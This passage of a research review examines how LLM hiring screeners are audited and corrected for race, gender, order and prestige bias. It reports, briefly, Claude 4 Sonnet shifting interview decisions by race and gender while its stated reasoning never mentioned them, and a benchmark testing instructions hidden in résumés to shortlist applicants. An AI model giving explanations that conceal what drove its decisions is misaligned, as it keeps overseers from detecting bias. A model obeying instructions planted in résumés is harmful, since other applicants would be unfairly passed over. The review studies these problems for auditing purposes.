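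The size of the gap depended on the model. For nurse practitioner jobs, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the Black candidate in 37% of equal pairs and the White candidate in 14%, while GPT-5 chose each in 8%. (The paper's figures on race for software engineers repeat its figures on gender exactly, which looks like a copying error. Its finding that models preferred White software engineers when they could abstain is therefore unreliable.)

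A model can usually score the better candidate higher and still change its decisions when the same qualifications are presented differently. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented each one's qualifications in five ways, including bullet points, paragraphs, AI-polished prose and the jumbled text that a badly converted file produces. Six small open models scored every résumé separately. The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the stronger candidate a higher score in 78% of unequal pairs, but changing the presentation changed its decision in 29.6% of comparisons. A simple keyword search changed its decision in only 4% of comparisons but was right less than half the time, so stability alone is not good evidence that a screening method works.

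The 29.6% includes changes from a tie to a narrow preference as well as outright reversals, and a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified to begin with. To find out which style the model prefers, an auditor would also need to compare the average scores for each style, which could reveal a norm about how a professional ought to write.

### How the test affects the result

Rewording the instructions can change a model's scores as much as replacing the model. When Castleman and colleagues slightly reworded theirs, the results were similar on average. But the new wording made Gemma 3 12B much more willing to abstain, and its criterion validity fell from 0.96 to 0.69 while its discriminant validity rose from 0.37 to 0.89.

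Test results can also depend on the kind of answer the model is asked to give. *Can AI Judge You?* tests how well language models judge candidates and whether they resist unauthorised orders, such as an instruction hidden in a résumé to shortlist the applicant. For the first part, four models assessed 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India using six answer formats, or "interfaces", including a yes-or-no decision, a score from 0 to 100 and a comparison of two candidates. Each model answered 20 times. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, for which a candidate did worse after losing three required qualifications.

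| Model | Yes-or-no decision | Score from 0 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 14 |

MiniMax-M3, for example, gave a backend engineer an average of 72.0 points, which fell to 59.5 without the three qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three extra ones. It shortlisted all three versions every time. An auditor who relied on yes-or-no answers could conclude that these qualifications didn't affect the model's judgment. The auditor could miss a preference about a degree or a career gap in the same way, and that preference would affect applicants once the employer ranked them by score.

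Scores have a different weakness, which is that they aren't comparable across models. The cutoff that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A candidate with 60 points would probably pass with the first and fail with the second, so an employer that changes models needs to reset its cutoff.

When a model compares candidates side by side, the order in which they appear can affect its choice. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time, but they could also declare a tie, so they didn't necessarily prefer the weaker one. With four candidates, the strongest did best when listed last.

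A model's preference for the candidate listed first can look like a racial preference. Suppose a model ignores race but gives 2 extra points to whoever comes first. If an audit compares otherwise identical candidates and always lists the White-named one first, that candidate wins every time. Showing each pair in both orders removes this false racial gap, because each candidate then wins once.

But an order preference can also hide a gap, even in a balanced audit. Suppose the model gives 2 points to the candidate listed first and 1 point to a candidate with a White name. When the White-named candidate comes first, they win by 3 points to 0. When the Black-named candidate comes first, they win by 2 points to 1. Each candidate wins once, so the audit misses the preference for White names. Real models are less consistent, so the audit would detect part of that preference. Scoring the candidates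 separately would reveal all of it.

Vohra and Ravikiran compared the order effect with demographic effects in a preregistered audit, meaning that they fixed the main test before collecting data. In the ranking tests, the effect of coming first was 0.094 standard deviations, and the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The data aren't enough to establish that the order effect is larger, but it is at least comparable to the effects that such audits are meant to detect.

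Here the first candidate had the advantage, but in *Can AI Judge You?* the last one did. Auditors therefore can't apply a standard correction and have to vary the order themselves. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that listing the same candidates in a different order markedly changed their chances with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model directly on lists of candidates can cause severe position bias, so an employer can make the problem worse by training its own model. The paper's tests also shuffled the letters that labelled the candidates, because a model may pick "A" more often than "B" regardless of which candidate each letter labels.

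Allowing ties can falsely reassure an auditor in a different way. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. The models also tied every time when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and never when they differed in quality, which suggests that the models were not recognising a test about race and hiding a preference. An auditor can therefore learn almost nothing about racial bias from four identical applications. Vohra and Ravikiran instead mixed applications of different quality and rotated the names, so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position.

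Forbidding ties has the opposite problem. In *Beyond the Name*, when models had to choose, they selected minority candidates only 39% as often as Anglo candidates, a selection-rate ratio of 0.39. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the gap, which they call spurious, disappeared.

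The preference's disappearance when ties are allowed doesn't alone prove that the model had none, since a model with a slight preference would also declare a tie. The nearly identical separate scores are better evidence that any preference was tiny. But an employer with one interview place left can't declare a tie, and even a tiny preference could then decide who gets the place. The test should therefore allow ties only if the real system does.

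The test format can also change which group seems worst off. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which used anonymised résumés with subtle cultural clues, Indian candidates ranked lowest when models compared candidates directly. When the models scored and shortlisted candidates instead, Malay women ranked lowest.

Auditors can guard against some of these mistakes. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in their medical rankings to check that their method would find them. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. They also found that their schedule had accidentally given weaker applications to Black names. This made it seem that rewording the instructions had lowered those applicants' scores by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the new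 wording was only 0.01 points.

Single examples can mislead as well. *Can AI Judge You?* found no significant average difference between surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected Scheduled Castes and Tribes and other surnames. Yet GPT-OSS-120B gave one version of an engineer's résumé a score of 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar", which has a protected-group surname, and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and others went in the opposite direction, so they are better evidence of instability than of caste bias. In a parallel test with American names, 29 comparisons between groups were significant for Nemotron-3-Ultra and none were for the other three models, although the paper's introduction reports little or no bias in any of the four.

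### Looking inside the model

All these tests examine a model's answers. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also examine its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes a text. A concept direction is a direction in activation space that tracks an idea, such as gender or expertise.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, constructed a direction for expertise. They wrote sentences for an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and for a novice, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They ran both sets through a model and subtracted one average from the other:

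*e* = average activation for expert sentences − average activation for novice sentences

To score a new text, they took the activation *h* at its last token and measured how far it extends in the direction of *e*, which is called a projection:

*E* = (*h* · *e*) / ‖*e*‖

If activations had only two numbers and *e* were (3, 4), its length ‖*e*‖ would be 5. An activation of (2, 1) would score (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2, and an activation of (1, 3) would score 3, which is closer to the expert end. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

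The researchers then gave three models 2,000 work questions from 20 professions, followed by a short statement about who was asking. Expertise scores were higher for adults than for children and usually higher for people in the relevant profession, but they also varied with race and income, which shouldn't matter. Gemma-2-2B scored White and Black users above Hispanic and Asian ones, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Stating the person's profession generally reduced these differences in two of the models, but often increased them in Gemma-2-9B.

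The models' answers showed much less of this. Fuentes and Mueller measured how difficult the answers were to read, expecting a model to use simpler language with someone it took for a novice. The reading level hardly changed with race or gender, but it did change with income. A model could still be more patronising or less thorough with one group while writing at the same level for everyone, so the study doesn't show that the answers were equal in every respect.

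To test whether the direction affects hiring, the researchers used steering. They added a multiple of *e* to a model's activations, or subtracted one, while the model decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job. The 111 résumés appeared under names that signalled different races and genders.

| Model | Steered towards novice | No steering | Steered towards expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% hired | 49.6% | 74.6% |
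| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% hired | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% hired | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Steering the models along the expertise direction can change their hiring decisions, but this doesn't show that they normally decide this way. The candidates Llama-3-8B rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it hired. Steering that model towards "collaboration" or "adaptability" also raised its hiring rate to 100%, and the directions for most such qualities were similar to one another. The expertise direction may therefore represent general praise as much as expertise.

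The hiring experiment didn't reproduce the demographic differences either. Fuentes and Mueller suggest in their main text that it did, but in their appendix they report no significant differences between groups in hiring rates or expertise scores. In Gemma-2-9B, for instance, the average scores of the four groups ranged only from 67.0 to 67.3. The hidden differences come from the question task, in which people stated their race or income outright. All three models are small and date from 2024, so larger and newer models may behave differently.

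*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) offers stronger evidence that a racial difference hidden in a model's activations can affect its decisions. The researchers subtracted the model's average activations for names associated with one race from those for another, then used the difference to steer the model, which turned some approvals into denials. When they did the same with pairs of names from a single racial group as a control, the differences were much smaller and had far less effect, so the first result wasn't just a response to any change of name.

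A yes-or-no answer can conceal a difference in how a model scores two applicants, and that difference may still matter when the decisions are equal. Suppose a model says "yes" whenever some internal score is above 5, and changing the name lowers the score from 8 to 7. Both applicants get through. If the employer then tells the model to be more selective and the threshold rises to 7.5, only the one who scored 8 does. This could be why instructions to be selective brought out gaps in models that had seemed fair.

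A model can represent a candidate's gender without using it to judge them, since it also needs that information to choose the right pronoun. Steering is also an artificial test. In their question task, Fuentes and Mueller set the strength at five to ten times the difference between expert and novice sentences, presumably far more than a name would contribute. A more realistic test would shift the activations only as much as changing the name does.

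A difference that appears only in a model's activations is best treated as a sign of where to test next, for instance with a stricter hiring threshold or a more detailed prompt. It isn't evidence of discrimination by itself, because applicants are affected by the model's decisions, not its activations. An employer that uses a commercial model usually can't examine its activations and would have to rely on the developer.

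### Choosing a test

The right test depends on what the auditor wants to know.

| Question | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Does an applicant's apparent race or gender change the decision? | Name swap, using the employer's own prompt |
| Can the model recognise a better candidate? | Pairs with a known better candidate |
| Does it ignore irrelevant details? | Equal pairs, with the option to abstain |
| Do style and order affect the decision? | The same candidates, rewritten and reordered |
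| How much does a degree or a career gap count? | Factorial experiment |
| Could a hidden association affect later decisions? | Projection and steering, with access to the model |

None of the validity tests above measures prestige. Castleman and colleagues used placeholders for employers and universities in their instructions for writing résumés, so their pairs didn't deliberately contrast famous names with obscure ones. An auditor could adapt the method, but the employer would first have to decide whether a university's reputation is relevant to the job. If it isn't, two candidates who differ only in their university are equal, and the model should abstain. If reputation is relevant, the axioms require the model to prefer the candidate from the more prestigious university when all else is equal, but they don't specify how strong that preference should be.

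To measure how much a model favors graduates of famous universities, the auditor would vary the university independently of experience, skills and country. The model would score candidates separately and also choose between pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. The test also needs a control, such as swapping one elite university for another in the same country, because any change of name may alter some decisions. The result is easiest to discuss as a trade-off. For example, a graduate of a little-known university might need two more years of experience to have the same chance of being chosen as a graduate of a famous one. A hiring manager can judge whether that is reasonable much more easily than they can judge a regression coefficient.

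Such a test needs many pairs. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number required is roughly

*N* ≈ 7.85 × *d* / *g*²

where *d* is the share of pairs in which the two candidates get different answers and *g* is the gap. If 10% of pairs get different answers and the true gap is 2 percentage points, the auditor needs about 2,000 pairs. At the same 10%, the roughly 110 hiring pairs that Basu and Chakraborty used to test prestige would reliably reveal only a gap of about 8 points or more.

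To test how a model judges career paths, the auditor would change only the order or dates of the jobs. Two applicants might each have six years in software and two in teaching, but one taught first and the other taught between software jobs. If the model scores the first applicant higher, it is responding to the order of the jobs. The auditor should also vary the current job, since the score may depend mainly on that.

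These experiments would measure a norm but not show that the model inherited it. Showing inheritance requires comparing models trained on different data, for example by fine-tuning one copy of a model on real decisions and another on shuffled ones. For a platform's ranker, the company would have to run the tests.

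## How inherited hiring norms can be corrected

A developer who finds an unwanted norm can hide information from the model, change how it learns, instruct it differently, edit its activations or reorder the list it produces. An employer that uses a commercial model has fewer options, because it usually can't change how the model learns or see its activations. Researchers have mostly tested these corrections on race and gender, where people widely agree that a name should make no difference. It is much less clear how far anyone should correct a preference for famous universities.

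### Hiding names

Masking removes information from an application before a model or a recruiter sees it. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested masking in their Japanese experiment, in which models scored women slightly higher than men. They used OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-source model that detects personal information, to replace each name with a placeholder. The filter caught every name, and the advantage for women shrank from 0.139 points on a ten-point scale to about 0.004.

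Removing the names was bound to eliminate any systematic difference in scores, because the résumés in each pair were otherwise identical. Any remaining difference was noise. The models gave identical résumés different scores 17% of the time, even though the researchers had chosen the setting that should make answers repeatable.

GPT-4o refused 42% of the masked requests, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. The masking results therefore cover only the other four models. If an employer's software counted a refusal as a rejection, it could turn away applicants without anyone noticing.

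Real applications also contain proxies for race and gender, so a gap can remain after names are removed. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) used about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs to compare nine general language models with Match Score, a hiring model made by their employer, Eightfold.ai. Software removed names, locations and telephone numbers from the résumés, and no model received the candidates' race or gender.

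The researchers counted a candidate as selected if the candidate's score was at or above that model's median. The impact ratio is the selection rate of the least selected group divided by that of the most selected group. GPT-4o, for example, selected 59.3% of Native American candidates and 76.6% of Asian candidates, a ratio of 0.774. The table shows results for Match Score and three of the nine language models.

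| Model | AUROC | Lowest ratio by gender | Lowest ratio by race | Lowest ratio by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |

Anzenberg and colleagues blame the low ratios on bias in the language models, but their experiment can't establish that. They compared different people rather than the same résumé under two names. If the groups differed in experience or applied for different jobs, even a model that didn't use race could select them at different rates.

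The paper also suggests that outcomes are fairest when a system never considers race or sex. However, the language models didn't receive that information either, so hiding it can't explain why Match Score did better. The paper says that Match Score has safeguards against bias but doesn't describe them. Match Score's lead in accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because it had learned from hiring data and the language models had not. The test itself measured hiring outcomes, counting candidates as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview or an offer.

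### Hiding employers, schools and dates

A system can also leave out the facts that signal prestige. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* examines a recruitment company's matching tool that does this. Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden interviewed two recruiters and a developer, then mapped each step where information enters, changes or disappears.

The tool extracts features from every CV and job description and removes gendered language. It then compares CVs with job descriptions by meaning and by fixed rules, and adds up the results using set weights. Because it never extracts the names of employers or schools, or the dates of jobs, it can't reward a famous name or penalise a gap between jobs. This is a stronger guarantee than an instruction to ignore those details.

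The researchers did find one way the tool could disadvantage a group. After adding up the score, it applies a multiplier that favours people who live near the employer. Where neighbourhoods are segregated by income or ethnicity, this could work like redlining, the practice of denying services to particular districts. The rule was written by a person rather than learned from recruiters, so the company could delete it or use it only for jobs where distance matters.

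The map shows which influences are possible but not how large they are, and the study has no data on who got hired. Job titles and descriptions of experience remain in the tool and may still indicate gender or a prestigious career. The interviews also revealed that the recruiters didn't know the tool ignores the job description they enter if the client has already supplied one. Deleting an unnecessary requirement therefore might not change the ranking.

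Other products hide information about candidates from people. In 2021, LinkedIn introduced an option that replaces candidates' photos with an avatar and their names with random letters (Maurer, 2021, *New LinkedIn Feature Aims to Help Recruiters Reduce Bias When Sourcing*). Wellfound's recruiting platform lets recruiters hide employers, role titles and schools as well (*How do I hide candidate attributes on Source?*). Jobvite's software removes education from résumés, along with signs of gender, race, nationality and religion (*Bias Blocker De-identification Configuration*).

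Hiding a candidate's school from recruiters doesn't change the order if a model has already ranked candidates using their full profiles. It could still improve later models trained on recruiter engagement. Recruiters who can't see the school can't click on a profile because of it, so the engagement labels would contain less of that preference.

Masking an employer's name can also remove useful information. The job title "search engineer" may refer to very different work at a web search company and at a small online shop. Candidates who describe their work in detail would lose less than those who rely on the company's name.

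### Giving uncertain candidates a chance

Masking doesn't change the fact that a model learns only about the people a company has already considered. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li and colleagues tried to correct this by giving a bonus to candidates about whom the model was uncertain. In simplified form, the score is

score = predicted chance of being hired + *c* × uncertainty

where *c* sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the model gives one applicant a 30% chance, with an uncertainty of 2 points, because the firm has interviewed many similar people. It gives another applicant a 26% chance with an uncertainty of 10 points. If *c* is 1, the first scores 32 and the second scores 36, so the second gets the interview. The result then goes into the training data. As the firm interviews more people like the second applicant, the uncertainty shrinks and so does the bonus. After that, the model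 keeps choosing such people only if enough of them have turned out to be good to raise their predicted chance.

This method is called an upper confidence bound because it ranks applicants by an optimistic estimate of their chances. Li and colleagues compared it with their standard model, which chose the applicants with the best predicted chances.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Estimated share hired |
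| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with the uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Out of 100 interviews, the model with the bonus would therefore produce about 5 fewer hires than the standard model. It would still produce 17 more than the recruiters' choices did, while more than doubling the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees. Both models chose more women than the recruiters had.

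The uncertainty bonus goes to unfamiliar combinations of characteristics, whatever the applicant's race. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the models, Black, Hispanic and female applicants still made up larger shares of those selected than under the recruiters. The main difference from the version that could see these characteristics was that more Asian and fewer White applicants were selected. The bonus also led to better hires than a standard model with quotas for each group, and it doesn't require a firm to reserve interviews by race or sex.

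The estimated hiring rates are reliable only if recruiters hadn't noticed anything missing from the data. Li and colleagues could check this because the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters had been spotting hidden talent, the few applicants strict recruiters let through should have done better in interviews, but they didn't. Among borderline applicants, those with high scores from the exploring model were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

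The researchers tested both models by replaying past applications, and the firm did not use either one. A model could learn from an applicant it chose only if the firm had also interviewed that person. A real trial could give the exploring model more to learn from.

Exploration can correct a firm's lack of information about candidates, but not its preferences. Graduates of colleges from which the firm rarely interviews should also get an exploration bonus, since the model has little data on them. But the training label is still whether the firm hired someone, so if its interviewers dislike those colleges, the model will learn, after enough interviews, to give their graduates low scores. To correct that, the firm would need to train the model on job performance.

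### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest correction is to instruct the model in the prompt to ignore race and gender. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. They gave models real résumés for IT jobs under names that signalled different races and genders, and asked whether to interview each candidate.

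With a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work. The four open models tested had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture, taken from public careers pages. Adding details about Meta raised Mistral Small 24B's gap from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer "yes" or "no".

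Asking those three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under this rule, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.) The gaps reached 12 points in the main results and 15 points with some combinations of model, instruction and company details.

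Whenever realistic details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. To test whether the praise of diversity in Meta's description of its culture was the reason, the researchers deleted every such phrase. The gaps stayed about the same size.

The models' explanations didn't reveal this bias. The researchers searched them for mentions of race and gender and had GPT-4o review them, but found none. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it was 10 to 11 percentage points more likely to interview Black candidates and women. For 63 résumés, changing only the demographic signal changed the decision, but the model's reasoning never mentioned that signal, so a recruiter who read the reasoning would see no sign of this kind of bias.

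Hoffstedde and colleagues also found little benefit from telling the models, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The women's advantage was 0.162 points without the instruction and 0.137 with it, a change that could easily be chance. They tested only one wording, and another might work better, but the Bocconi researchers also found that asking for gender neutrality changed very little.

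Instructions may still help despite these results. Karvonen and Marks included an anti-bias instruction in all the prompts for their main realistic results, and the gaps might have been even larger without it. Their scenarios also mostly lacked a detailed job description, which a real screener would normally have, and the models they tested are now at least a generation old. An instruction is easy to add, and an employer can find out whether it works by running a name-swap test with its full prompt.

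### Editing the model's activations

An instruction asks the model not to use race, while an edit to its activations tries to make race unavailable. Karvonen and Marks used a method called affine concept editing, which shifts each activation to a neutral point between two groups. For race, they did this at every layer of the model:

1. They ran the model on short, artificial scenarios about White and Black people, and averaged the activations for each group. Call the averages *r*₁ and *r*₂.
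2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by its usual spread, so that naturally variable numbers wouldn't dominate. They then scaled the result to a length of 1. This gives the concept direction *u*.
3. They measured how far each group's average extends along *u* and took the midpoint, *b* = ½(*r*₁ · *u* + *r*₂ · *u*).
4. Whenever the model processed a new résumé, they moved every activation *v* to that midpoint along *u*, and left everything at right angles to *u* alone:

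*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

For example, if *u* = (0.6, 0.8), *b* = 2 and *v* = (5, 0), then *v* · *u* = 3 and *v*′ = (5, 0) − 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.4, −0.8), whose component along *u* is 2.

The researchers made the same edit for gender. Both groups now have the same value along each direction, so any part of the model that uses only one of those directions can't distinguish between the groups. The model could still encode race in a form that a single direction doesn't capture.

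In the settings where instructions had failed, the edit usually reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point and always kept them below 2.5. When résumés without names listed membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over Georgetown and Emory. The edit also greatly reduced this gap, even though the artificial scenarios had nothing to do with those colleges. This suggests that the models were using the colleges as a proxy for race, although the colleges could differ in other ways too.

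To measure the cost, the researchers gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, before and after the edit.

| Model | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

The loss was tiny for two of the models, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.71 points, or about one in twenty of the questions it had answered correctly. A cruder edit that set the value along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Neither group's normal value was probably near zero, so this pushed the activations far outside their usual range.

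In settings with no bias to correct, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%. But neither this result nor an exam shows whether an edited model still recognises the better candidate. Running the criterion validity test before and after the edit would show whether it does.

Karvonen and Marks cite a less successful earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025), who removed about half of the racial bias from two small models but found that their edit worked poorly when the prompt changed. The newer method also needs to be tested with different prompts on current models. It requires access to the model's activations, so an employer that uses a commercial model would have to ask the developer to make the edit.

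### Re-ranking the results

A company can also leave the model unchanged and reorder the list of candidates it produces. LinkedIn did this for gender in Recruiter. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) explain that they chose this approach because it works with any ranking model and also covers changes that other rules make to the list after scoring. They call it a "fail-safe" that can complement better training data.

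Their algorithm, DetGreedy, starts with each group's share *p* of the people who match the recruiter's search. Among the first *k* results, a group should have at least *pk* people, rounded down, and at most *pk*, rounded up. The algorithm fills the list from the top:

1. If a group would fall below its minimum at the next place, it takes the highest-scoring remaining person from that group. If several groups would, it takes the best person from any of them.
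2. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring remaining person from any group that hasn't reached its maximum.

Suppose 40% of the people who match a search are women. The table shows the first ten results, with invented scores, before and after re-ranking.

| Place | By score alone | After re-ranking | Reason for the choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Man, 95 | Man, 95 | Highest score |
| 2 | Man, 94 | Man, 94 | Highest score |
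| 3 | Man, 92 | Woman, 89 | Minimum for women is now 1 |
| 4 | Man, 91 | Man, 92 | Highest score |
| 5 | Man, 90 | Woman, 84 | Minimum for women is now 2 |
| 6 | Woman, 89 | Man, 91 | Highest score |
| 7 | Man, 88 | Man, 90 | Highest score |
| 8 | Man, 86 | Woman, 82 | Minimum for women is now 3 |
| 9 | Man, 85 | Man, 88 | Highest score |
| 10 | Woman, 84 | Woman, 80 | Minimum for women is now 4 |

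The number of women in the first ten rises from two to four. Two men, with scores of 86 and 85, drop out, and two women, with scores of 82 and 80, replace them. The order within each gender stays the same.

LinkedIn tested the algorithm for three weeks in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, half of whom got the re-ranked results. The share of searches that met the minimum for both genders throughout the list rose from 33% to 95%. The researchers also measured skew, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top results to its target share. For the worse-off gender in the top 100, average skew improved from −0.259 to −0.011, or from about 77% of its target share to about 99%.

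The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn then extended the re-ranking to all Recruiter users. The result is good evidence that improving representation did little harm to LinkedIn's own measure of success, which isn't job performance.

The correction also can't help people who never get on the list. Suppose 100 people could do a job, 40 of them women, but a keyword filter removes ten of the women because they listed fewer skills. Women are now 30 of the remaining 90, so the algorithm's target becomes 33% instead of 40%, and meeting it would leave the filter's effect in place.

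### Does LinkedIn still re-rank by gender?

LinkedIn doesn't seem to have said recently whether it still uses the algorithm. MIT Technology Review (2021) described it as a working part of the product, and noted that the job site Monster didn't correct for bias in the same way. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets out a broader framework that separates equal treatment of members by the AI from the fairness of the product as a whole, but the framework doesn't show which algorithms LinkedIn uses.

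The best recent evidence comes from outside LinkedIn. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of Recruiter, to collect the rankings of about 26,000 candidates between December 2024 and May 2025. They guessed gender mainly from first names, and the guesses matched their own labels for 95% of the 5,700 profiles they checked by hand.

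In nearly every search for a specific position, women made up a smaller share of the first 25 results than of the whole list. The gap almost disappeared after about 75 results. Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still uses some kind of demographic re-ranking, but that it works less well at the top of the list.

The shrinking gap is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a ranker with no gender correction could produce a similar pattern. Counted from the top, the gender balance of any list must match the list's overall balance by the end, and six of the eight searches with the most complete data returned fewer than 200 people.

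Under-representation at the very top doesn't rule out DetGreedy either. In the ten-place example, the first two people are men even after re-ranking, because the algorithm adds a woman only when a minimum requires it. The auditors allowed for the fact that a short list can't match every percentage exactly, but not for this delay. For a sharper test, they could count how often women were a full person or more short of their target, since DetGreedy never lets this happen to either gender when there are only two. They would have to allow for wrong guesses about gender and for candidates whom Recruiter Lite hides.

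The audit also repeated searches on later days and found that women were about 7 percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out of the top 25 or the top 50. Re-ranking a single list can't fix this, because each day's list could have a perfect gender balance while individual women had less time to be noticed.

### Which norms should be removed?

Even for gender, these corrections don't all have the same aim. Suppose the model in the ten-place example ignores gender. It would pass a name-swap test, but women would get only two of the first ten places. Re-ranking would give them four. But a man who scored 86 would lose his place to a woman who scored 80, so a candidate's gender would affect the result.

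Which outcome is fairer depends largely on whether the scores are accurate. If the model underrates women because they describe their work differently, re-ranking moves some of them to where they should have ranked. If the scores are accurate, re-ranking trades some predicted quality for representation. Jain and colleagues pursue both equal treatment and equity, the first in the model and the second separately in the product.

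Still, the target for names is clear, since a name should not affect a score. Most people would object to scoring two otherwise identical résumés differently because one says Emily and the other Lakisha, even if names happened to predict performance. There is no similar agreement about how much prestige should count, because a degree may be real evidence of ability. Hoffmann and colleagues mention economic principles, recruiters' preferences and wider social norms as possible standards for a model's weights, and these can lead to very different weights.

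Suppose 52% of graduates of famous universities would do well in a job, compared with 50% of other graduates with otherwise identical résumés, but recruiters act as if the figures were 60% and 50%. A developer who wants accurate predictions should aim for a difference of 2 points. One who wants the model to agree with recruiters should aim for 10, and one who thinks the university shouldn't count should aim for zero. Correcting the model from 10 points to 2 would meet the first aim, move it away from the second and fall short of the third.

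This may be one reason so little work exists on correcting prestige bias. Ranjan and Gupta recommended fine-tuning models before using them to screen résumés, but did not try it. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache write that bias toward educational prestige has persisted in hiring even where post-training has reduced demographic bias. A search found no published experiment that reduces a language model's preference for prestigious universities or employers and measures the result, though one may exist. The matching tool that the Umeå researchers studied leaves out institution names, but nobody compared its choices with those of a version that kept them.

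Some of the methods for correcting race and gender bias could be adapted to university prestige. A developer could build a prestige direction from pairs of résumés, one naming a famous university and the other an obscure one, then move every candidate's representation to the midpoint along that direction. The universities in each pair would have to be in the same country, or the edit would mix prestige with nationality. The edit might also damage the model's judgment of ability, since the directions for different kinds of praise can be very similar.

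Re-ranking would require someone to decide what share of places should go to graduates of less famous universities. It also becomes harder as the number of groups grows. Two genders and two levels of prestige make four groups, and Geyik and colleagues show that the DetGreedy algorithm can fail to give every group its minimum share of places when there are four or more groups. Their other algorithm, DetConstSort, always meets these minimums.

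Hiding the university is simpler, and an employer with good performance records could estimate what it would lose. It would train one model with university names and one without, then compare how well they predict the performance of people it hired later. If the model without names predicts equally well, the employer loses nothing measurable by hiding them; if it predicts less well, the employer can decide whether to accept the loss of accuracy. The result would apply only to the kinds of people the employer already hires, so it would also need to interview some applicants from universities it has usually passed over.

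## What deployed hiring systems do to applicants, and what the law requires

Most of the tests described so far used invented candidates or replayed old applications. They can show how a model would treat people, but not how many people a deployed system has rejected. Vendors rarely share the records that would show this. One vendor gave independent researchers more than four million application records, but its system scored applicants on games, not on their profiles.

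### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, assessed every application.

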